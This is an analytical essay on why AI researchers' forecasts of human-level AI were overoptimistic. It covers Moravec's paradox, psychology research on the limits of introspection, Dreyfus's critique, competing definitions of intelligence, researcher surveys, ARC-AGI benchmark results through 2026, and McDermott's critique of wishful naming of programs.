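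Moravec judged that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic and about equal to them in narrow reasoning such as chess, but far behind in perception and movement. In *The Universal Robot* he recalled that William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand, reaching 707 digits in 1873 but getting every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. In *Robots That Rove* Moravec estimated that vision with images takes a billion neurons, while the smartest insects have a million brain cells in total.

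Moravec's paradox cannot explain overoptimism on its own, because somebody who gets the order of difficulty wrong may still get the total right. A forecaster might allow 5 years for seeing and 20 for mathematics when the reverse is true, and her total of 25 years would still be correct. Her mistake begins to matter when part of the work is finished. If researchers do the mathematics first, they finish it in 5 years, and she concludes that the hard part is over and 5 years remain, when 20 do. If they start with seeing, which takes 20 years, she expects mathematics to take another 20 when it needs only 5.

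People who judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them will therefore be too optimistic if machines first master the tasks that feel hard, and too pessimistic if the order is reversed. AI research began with tasks that feel hard, such as playing draughts and proving theorems, and Minsky cited early successes at these just before his 1967 forecast. Simon fits this explanation less well, because he expected work in rough surroundings to be among the last things machines took over.

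Researchers may also have got the order wrong for a reason unrelated to introspection. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that the design of ordinary computers had strongly influenced AI's models of thought and led the field in particular directions. People who work every day with machines that carry out explicit steps one at a time may come to think of intelligence that way too, regardless of how their own thinking feels. This is still a version of the limited-understanding explanation, because researchers with a good theory of intelligence would not have needed to base one on their computers.

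### The Summer Vision Project

The standard illustration of Moravec's paradox is a 1966 MIT project. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan to build "a significant part of a visual system", though in the popular version of the story the laboratory expected students to solve computer vision over the summer. Seymour Papert, who led the AI group with Minsky, wanted to make good use of the summer workers and chose vision partly because they could work on separate parts of it independently. He divided the system into ten components and assigned them to eleven named people.

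In July, the group planned to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders with plain faces and a plain background. In August it would move on to similar shapes with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. The finished system would name objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones.

Even this smaller plan was much too optimistic. Minsky and Papert's *1968–1969 Progress Report*, which covers some work up to February 1970, shows that computer vision was still a major research topic for the same laboratory. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan dates the breakthrough in object recognition to around 2012, forty-six years after Papert's memo. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven and later a leading computer scientist,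 does not remember the document he wrote about his vision programs and calls it "of no technical interest" in *Summer Vision Programs*.

The memo is close to a real case of the researcher who sees 5 parts out of 20. Papert listed the parts with a name beside each, and he classed detecting shading and highlights as "elementary". But he never suggested that vision would be easy because people find it easy, and he thought a working system would be a landmark in pattern recognition. Engineers in any field can draw up a list that is too short, and people commonly expect their own projects to go faster than similar ones have, which is known as the planning fallacy. The memo is therefore good evidence that an expert underestimated vision, but only weak evidence that introspection was the reason.

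In his reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert complained about critics who settle questions about machines "by appeal to introspection". They notice that being human doesn't feel like being a computer and conclude that computers cannot think. So introspection can also make AI look harder than it is.

### One second of thought

Andrew Ng's rule of thumb is that engineers can probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell cites it as evidence that the mistake survived into the age of deep learning. She thinks Ng vastly underestimated the complexity of unconscious perception and thought. A task that takes less than a second can still involve an enormous amount of processing, because billions of neurons operate in parallel.

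However, Ng may not have been judging by how tasks feel. By 2016 neural networks were good at recognising images and speech, which people do in a moment, and his rule describes those successes fairly well. Forecasting from what a method has already done is more defensible than forecasting from introspection, although it can also fail. The rule also covers only quick tasks, so machines that solve problems that take mathematicians years are not counterexamples. It is limited to mental tasks too, which excludes most of robotics. Ng called a later version "highly imperfect".

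The rule is too vague as a forecast to be strong evidence either way. "Probably" and "the near future" can be read many ways, and nobody has listed the things people do in under a second and checked how many of them machines can now do.

### How much people know about their own thinking

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people have little access to the processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions to problems. Psychologists have long accepted that people cannot observe their own perception, and the paper treats this and a similar point about memory as settled. If you ask someone for her mother's maiden name, she can answer at once but can't tell you how she found it.

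In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the experimenters asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered prompts such as "name a detergent". Learning the pair "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide. Across eight such pairs, the frequency of the expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered nearly all the pairs, but almost never gave them as the reason for an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

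Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Everyone who had earlier been shown a different, useless hint credited that one instead.

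These studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And if learning a word pair raises the share of students who give an answer from 10% to 20%, about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway, so "Tide is the best-known detergent" was probably the right explanation for many of them.

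Researchers also dispute what the results mean. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused a mental process with its causes, and that a shopper who doesn't know why she preferred one pair may still be aware of deciding. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that *Telling More Than We Can Know* was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness, but that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. The distinction between a process and its causes does little to help AI, because an engineer who wants to build a machine that chooses needs to know what produces a choice, and being aware of deciding doesn't provide that knowledge.

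If Nisbett and Wilson are right, much of people's reasoning is hidden from them, as perception is, and the usual account of Moravec's paradox is wrong to assume that they observe their reasoning clearly. People are usually stumped when asked how they see or remember, but they explain their judgements fluently and often wrongly. These explanations may mislead a designer more than having no explanation would. For example, the specialists consulted for expert systems left out the common sense they relied on.

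The only evidence here suggests that AI researchers' training may not protect them. The two psychologists admitted that they had been no better at predicting what would influence people than the people were at reporting it.

### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how much people overestimate their understanding of ordinary devices. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing how the device worked, and read an expert's explanation.

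When participants rated their understanding again during the study, their ratings fell. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that many were shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals, so a general tendency to boast does not fully explain it.

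Part of the drop could be regression to the mean, which Julianne Wilson discusses in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the second time, whatever happens in between. This would not obviously explain why ratings fell for zips but hardly at all for films. In Wilson's own experiments, people who had explained some devices also lowered their ratings of similar devices they had not explained, and the effect partly lasted for a week.

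Most of this research concerns people rating their understanding of things they are not experts in. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) is closer to an AI researcher's situation. It found that well-educated people accurately judged how well they could explain most topics, but overrated how well they could explain topics in the field they had studied. Ylikoski gives a reason to expect scientists at the edge of knowledge to overrate their understanding even more. A laboratory participant can compare her explanation of a zip with an expert's, but a scientist studying something no one yet understands has no correct explanation to compare hers with, and may not know what a complete one would look like.

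A correct result can strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, had to work out which of three dice outcomes was most probable. He calculated the right answer but gave a wrong reason for it, one that would have misled him about slightly different dice problems. Similarly, when an AI researcher's program succeeds on a small problem, her explanation of why it works seems right, and she may not discover a mistake in it until she tries a larger problem.

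On the other hand, programming should dispel the illusion better than almost anything else, because a reader can fill gaps in an explanation without noticing, but a computer does not supply steps the programmer forgot. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, Heck (2026) recommends formal models for exposing gaps in scientists' understanding, and a program is a very strict formal model. If writing programs affects researchers as writing explanations affected Rozenblit and Keil's participants, their confidence should be high before serious attempts and fall afterward. Forecasts of human-level AI roughly followed this pattern between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s.

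However, participants in these experiments rated their understanding of a device and did not estimate how long it would take to build. People who overrate their understanding plausibly also overlook parts of the work and so expect to finish too soon, but these studies do not test that. Shannon and Rochester are also harder to explain this way, because they said plainly that they did not know how the brain worked. Any illusion they had would have to be about how much was missing from an explanation they knew was incomplete.

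### An untested paradox

Narayanan's objection in AI as Normal Technology is that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a fair sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and compare the two. Researchers have instead relied on the tasks that interest them. His examples fall into four groups:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
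| **Easy for people** | Measuring how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

Nobody discusses tic-tac-toe, because programmers solved it long ago, and few serious researchers work on predicting hit songs, because they make no progress. Researchers focus on soccer, which people show is possible, and on web search, which is useful. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 like each of these four. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If we leave out the 50 tasks that nobody discusses, every remaining task is either easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse. The correlation becomes −1, and researchers' choice of what to discuss would have created the whole paradox.

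The argument shows that the evidence for the paradox is poor, but not that the paradox is false. Narayanan hasn't counted the tasks in each group either, and it isn't clear how anyone could, since there is no agreed way to divide human abilities into tasks. Doubts about the paradox also predate its name. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) called it a myth that machines could take over people's higher reasoning fairly easily but would struggle with abilities people share with animals, such as recognition. Newell was Simon's longtime collaborator, so he had a stake in the reputation of programs that reasoned, but he also knew how much work they had taken.

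Mitchell's explanation doesn't require a negative correlation between felt effort and machine difficulty, only that felt effort is a bad guide and that forecasters relied on it. Even if the correlation were zero, someone who relied on felt effort would still have thought vision was easy for machines. Tic-tac-toe doesn't affect the date of human-level AI, because automating it takes almost no work. The date depends on the tasks that are hard for machines, and forecasters underestimated some of them because those tasks felt easy to people.

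Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning included STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 that solved problems such as stacking blocks. Such programs worked only in small, closed domains with complete rules, and they failed on real problems. Narayanan suggests that human reasoning may depend on everything animal brains learned earlier, and so may not be a separate skill that a machine could easily acquire. If so, Moravec was right that people underestimated the difficulty of perception, but he made the same mistake about reasoning.

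### The paradox in 2026

Some of the best-known examples of tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines no longer hold. Vision used to be one, but Narayanan notes in AI as Normal Technology that people stopped citing it after machine vision suddenly improved in 2012 and 2013. In 2021 Mitchell still listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and language models now do it fluently.

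Physical skill is the main remaining example of something easy for people and hard for AI. In chess, moving the pieces is still harder for a robot than choosing the moves. In January 2026 Narayanan gave soccer as an example, and he treated household robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as still to come. He warned against taking comfort from this, since robotics could have a breakthrough as sudden as the one in vision.

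He was more doubtful about reasoning, and wrote that replacing human experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". By September OpenAI had announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a result that Mukunda contrasts with their grade-school mathematics of three years earlier. He himself points out that machines improve fastest where feedback is immediate and accurate, and mathematics suits them in this respect because a proof, unlike a legal argument, can be checked exactly. Even so, a Millennium Prize problem is research mathematics, which is very different from stacking blocks.

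Machines have therefore not acquired abilities in the order that people find them difficult. They played good draughts before they could recognise a cup, recognised cups before they could do research mathematics, and did research mathematics before they could fold laundry in an ordinary home. A forecaster who judged difficulty by human effort would have been too optimistic in 1960, when machines were beginning to prove theorems but could not yet recognise objects. By 2015, when object recognition worked but research mathematics was still to come, the same method would have overestimated the difficulty of the remaining work.

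## Intelligence: whether success on one task is progress towards all

Anyone who judges AI's progress by what one program can do needs some idea of how that ability relates to the rest of intelligence. Two researchers who agree on what the program can do may still make very different forecasts because they disagree about what intelligence is. Suppose human-level AI requires ten separate abilities, and after five years of work a program has 90% of human skill at one of them and none at the other nine. A researcher who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity will put the program 90% of the way there and, at the same rate, expect to finish in about seven months. A researcher who counts ten abilities will put it at 9% and expect to need about fifty more years.

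A person's performance on one task is a fairly sensible guide to their general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without reference to this psychological research. A person who plays excellent chess can also hold a conversation and find the way home, so somebody who has only met human chess players will probably overestimate what else a chess program can do.

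### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The same year they repeated the forecast that a computer would prove an important mathematical theorem within ten years. Drawing on their work on logic and chess, they added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the extra problem-solving power needed. Dreyfus's 1965 paper recounts that their chess program was not yet fully debugged at the time. In its last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

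Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in school geometry, went further and based a dated forecast on that success. In 1960 he recalled that most people three years earlier had not expected such a program to exist by then. He wrote that hardly any expert would now dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years. They were not doing so in 1963. Gelernter and Simon's group provide some of what Mitchell's quotations lack, because they openly based forecasts on a first success. Gelernter was also overcorrecting for earlier pessimism.

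Outsiders overrated the geometry program too. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised it for finding a proof that he thought the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around 300 AD.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. He had seen it in machine translation, where researchers made so much progress in the first year that many thought a working system was close. In 1960 he explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the "few" left over were very hard. A group that solves 80 of 100 problems in its first year might expect to solve the other 20 in three months, because it assumes they are like the ones it has already solved. If each of them takes a year instead, the group needs another twenty years.

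Dreyfus went further than Bar-Hillel, on whose account the optimists will only be late in reaching AI. He argued that they will never reach it unless they change their method. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an influential AI anthology in 1963, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, someone who climbs a tree has made progress towards a moon landing. The climber is closer to the moon, but climbing further will never get him there. In a 2012 paper that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress.

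Belief in the continuum does not produce an early date by itself, because a forecaster also has to assume how fast progress will be. Feigenbaum and Feldman put the programs of 1963 at the low end of the continuum, and said only that nobody had shown an insurmountable obstacle further along. Knowing about the fallacy is not much protection either. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who collected other people's failed prophecies, passed on an estimate that a reliable machine for reading print was five years away, but more than five years later no such machine existed.

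### Dreyfus's record

Dreyfus thought people handle information in ways digital computers could not reproduce. A chess player notices that a rook looks undefended without checking every piece in turn, and only then starts to calculate. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but if he hears that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, he sees that this may matter too. No programmer can list all such facts in advance, and a program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish.

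Dreyfus sorted intelligent activity into four areas and accused researchers of generalising from the two where programs had succeeded to the two where they had not. His classification amounts to a forecast, though one without dates:

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Word-for-word dictionaries | Success | Early success |
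| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, draughts | Success | Programs that never lose |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Little success | Programs that beat the best players |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | Failure | Decades of poor results from hand-written rules, then success with neural networks |

Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about symbolic AI. Programs made of explicit rules broke down where the relevant facts depended on the situation, and expert systems were still breaking down in this way twenty years later. He also doubted Simon's ten-year forecasts two years before they fell due. He quoted with approval Shannon's idea of a computer that naturally operates in terms of patterns and whose individual components have no simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus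 and his brother Stuart later contrasted the symbolic school, which used logic, with a rival school that used statistics and modelled its systems on the brain.

Dreyfus's mistake was to infer the limits of digital computers from the limits of rules. He concluded that machines for everyday activity would have to be of an entirely different sort, but today's neural networks run on digital computers. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain, but dismissed this possibility because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take prohibitively long. The second reason was partly a judgement about computing power. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused him of concluding that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one would. This criticism of Dreyfus's general conclusion has held up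 well.

AI researchers mostly derided Dreyfus's 1965 paper, partly because of its tone. Dreyfus compared them to alchemists and accused them of producing "intellectual smog". Simon resented seeing the RAND Corporation's name on what he called garbage. Dreyfus also offered little to anyone who agreed with him, because he thought nobody could yet do anything directly towards building an intelligent machine. His weaker arguments made the stronger ones easy to dismiss. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* mocks a 1967 article in which he doubted that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong.

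Dreyfus's record complicates the claim that limited understanding explains the overoptimism. Researchers in 1965 lacked an account of intelligence, but they had a detailed published argument about what their programs were missing, and most did not take it seriously. Dreyfus had no scientific account of intelligence either, and he was too pessimistic. He reasoned from what human thinking is like, whereas the researchers reasoned from what their programs had done, and both methods left out something important.

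### Three definitions of the goal

Since then, several researchers have tried to say exactly what intelligence is. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined it in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 3-bit program has weight 1/8, and one with a 5-bit program has weight 1/32. If these were the only two environments, an agent that earned full reward in the simpler one and none in the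 other would score 0.125. An agent that earned half the reward in the simpler one and full reward in the other would score about 0.094. Nobody can calculate the real score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill, since a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. If we leave out some weights and averages, each task contributes

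$$\frac{GD}{P + E},$$

where $GD$ is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, $P$ is the relevant knowledge it started with, and $E$ is the experience it needed. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is much more intelligent by this measure, although they now play equally well.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses humans as the standard, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It uses ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and memory, from a leading theory of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a machine that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

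OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how much results can differ between these definitions. On the ability list it scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles based on Chollet's definition, it scored about 10%, although untrained people had solved every puzzle. Legg and Hutter's measure gives it a definite score, but nobody can calculate it. The results differ partly because the definitions treat training differently. The ability list gives GPT-5 full credit for its mathematics however much mathematics it was trained on, but under Chollet's definition, more training for the same skill means a lower score.

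Even within one definition, how far AI still has to go depends on how abilities are weighted, which is debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything new between sessions, however well it scores on other abilities. If long-term storage were worth half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the score for each ability as well, because a system that scored 90% overall with no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

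A definition has not settled arguments over whether AI has reached the goal. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. Marcus co-wrote the ability list, but according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he then shifted the debate to ten other requirements, taken from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

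### Two questions with nearly the same meaning

The best direct evidence that researchers have no clear target comes from surveys. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, and not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of each by these years:

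| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the respondents as a group predicted full automation about seventy years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two estimates.

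One reading is that "intelligence" made respondents think of something narrower than the definition given, perhaps the mental tasks on which researchers test their programs, while "occupations" made them think of plumbers and nurses. That would fit Mitchell's view. But the preceding questions also differed. People who got the labor question had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date. Some respondents may also have considered licensing and customers' preferences, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

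Naming hard jobs seems to make researchers' forecasts decades later, which is some support for the idea that forecasters overlook parts of the work until reminded of them. This doesn't show that the earlier date is overoptimistic, because reminding people of difficult cases can also make them too pessimistic, and neither date has arrived. But the researchers had no settled estimate of when machines would match people at everything, since a change of wording moved their answer by seventy years.

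### Whether intelligence needs a body

People use their bodies at work, but most AI researchers have left the body out of their idea of intelligence. In 1976 Newell and Simon proposed that a physical system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. She applies this criticism to neural networks too, which she compared in 2021 to a brain in a vat. Dreyfus had mentioned in a 1965 footnote the idea that intelligence depends on the body, but declined to defend it there.

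Mitchell's evidence comes mainly from research on people. The brain structures that control thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement, and abstract thought seems to reuse the brain's maps of the body. Everyday language is full of physical metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea. Mitchell also argues that emotions, social biases and a sense of self may be inseparable from human intelligence. She therefore distrusts thought experiments about a superintelligent machine that turns the Earth's resources into paperclips, because they assume great intelligence without common sense.

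This is good evidence about how people think, but weak evidence about what a machine needs. Children who count on their fingers use their bodies to do arithmetic, but a pocket calculator does it without one. Language models are stronger evidence that intelligence doesn't require a body, because they learned from text and by 2026 were doing research mathematics.

A defender of Mitchell's claim could answer that people wrote the text, so the models picked up what those people had learned through their bodies. That may well be true, but it would still mean that a machine can acquire this knowledge without a body of its own, and an AI forecaster mainly needs to know whether engineers must build one. Mitchell now says she is agnostic.

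Forecasts still depend on whether physical skills count. "Every task" in the surveys includes laying bricks, while Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude movement and touch from their list of abilities. Machines lag most in physical skills, so a forecaster using that list should give an earlier date than one using the surveys' definition, even if they agree about the speed of research.

### When a first step was a first step

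In 2021 Mitchell gave three examples of successes that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She was right to be suspicious of Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, solved new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law in 2023, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts. By September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

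These gains were broad. GPT-4 scored 27% on the ability list, and two years later GPT-5 scored 57% and improved on seven of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies in which the abilities of many AI systems correlated strongly with the computing power used for their initial training. So with language models, success on one task has often been a sign of progress on others, much as it is with people. The first-step inference was therefore fairly good for GPT-3, although it had been poor for Deep Blue.

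A careful observer could have seen in advance that Deep Blue's method was less general than GPT-3's. Deep Blue's engineers would have had to start almost from scratch to make it translate a sentence, whereas GPT-3 translated, summarised and wrote simple programs after a single course of training. A success is better evidence of general progress if the same method also works on tasks its designers did not have in mind. Bar-Hillel's warning still applies, because the remaining tasks may be harder, but Dreyfus's tree is a poor comparison for a method that keeps working on new kinds of task.

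The improvement did not extend to every ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, despite two years of rapid improvement in other areas. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap, for example by letting a model reread a very long record of its work instead of remembering it. They think people who mistake these workarounds for broad ability may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

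### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his definition into a series of tests, so researchers can check whether a careful definition leads to better forecasts. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, a person or machine sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a third version made of small games without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how few moves this takes compared with people.

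Language models did badly on these tests at first. ARC-AGI-1 scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024. At the earlier rate, that further rise would have taken more than fifty years. Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

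The same thing happened twice more, each time faster. The table combines ARC Prize's figures for December 2025, its May 2026 report *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the later scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
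| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-6's score of 99.9% depends on a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard setup, which keeps only the notes the model writes, its best score was 62.7%. Both scores are far above the less than 1% recorded in May.

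Chollet's definition helped him predict which methods would fail. He argued that making models larger would not by itself enable them to handle new problems, and The Decoder reports his evidence that even the very large GPT-4.5 reached only about 10% on the ARC puzzles. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that do not reason before answering were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The successes came from adding reasoning, as his view would suggest.

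The definition was much less help in predicting when progress would come. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the organisers expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games the machines could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers were too pessimistic, despite having a precise concept, a good test and data from about 500 people.

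The choice of tests probably encouraged this. Each new version consists of problems that people can solve and current machines cannot, so scores start near zero by design. A low score shows that a gap exists, but is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. Taking a first failure as a sign that the goal is far away is the reverse of the first-step fallacy.

High scores also need careful interpretation. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers had, intentionally or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles resembling the first two tests. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code. ARC-AGI-3 also counts only moves within a game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence counts all relevant experience, including training. A model can therefore learn a game in fewer moves than a person and still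 be less intelligent by that definition. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and the real world is more open-ended.

Legg also had an exact definition of intelligence, and he was far more optimistic than Chollet. Mitchell notes that in 2008 he predicted machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Nobody can compute the measure his definition gives, so he must have based the date on other assumptions about the speed of progress. Whether his forecast has already failed depends on how we define human level.

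## Understanding: what the names of programs and tests suggest

Most AI researchers have always worked on particular abilities, such as understanding, learning and reasoning, without a formal definition of intelligence. They often name their programs and tests after these abilities. Mitchell considers it a fallacy to treat such a name as evidence that a program has the ability.

### McDermott's renaming test

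The name a programmer gives a piece of code doesn't change how the computer runs it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers chose names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show, and McDermott thought he was more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether the researcher could still convince anybody that G0034 did some part of understanding.

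McDermott applied the same test to the facts in a program. Many programs of the time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). He renamed one label to get IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, which quotes him, then renames everything to get G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether that is about happiness or hamburgers. The program runs as it did before, so the reader's sense that it knew something about happiness came entirely from the English words.

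Renaming a program's parts doesn't show that the program lacks an ability. A good chess program will still win if its parts have meaningless names. The test only makes researchers base their claims about a program on what it does.

Wishful names matter for forecasts because they tend to overstate what programs can do. Researchers name a program after the whole ability they are aiming for, even when it has only a small part of that ability. Anyone who judges progress by names will therefore think more of the work is finished than is the case.

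McDermott also described researchers who finish version I of a program, identify its faults, and then behave as if they had already written version II. This discourages other people from writing version II, because it seems to have been done already, and misleads forecasters, who may count it among the field's achievements. He also criticized the belief that a program's problems would disappear if its parts could communicate in English, an idea that only replaces one unsolved problem with another.

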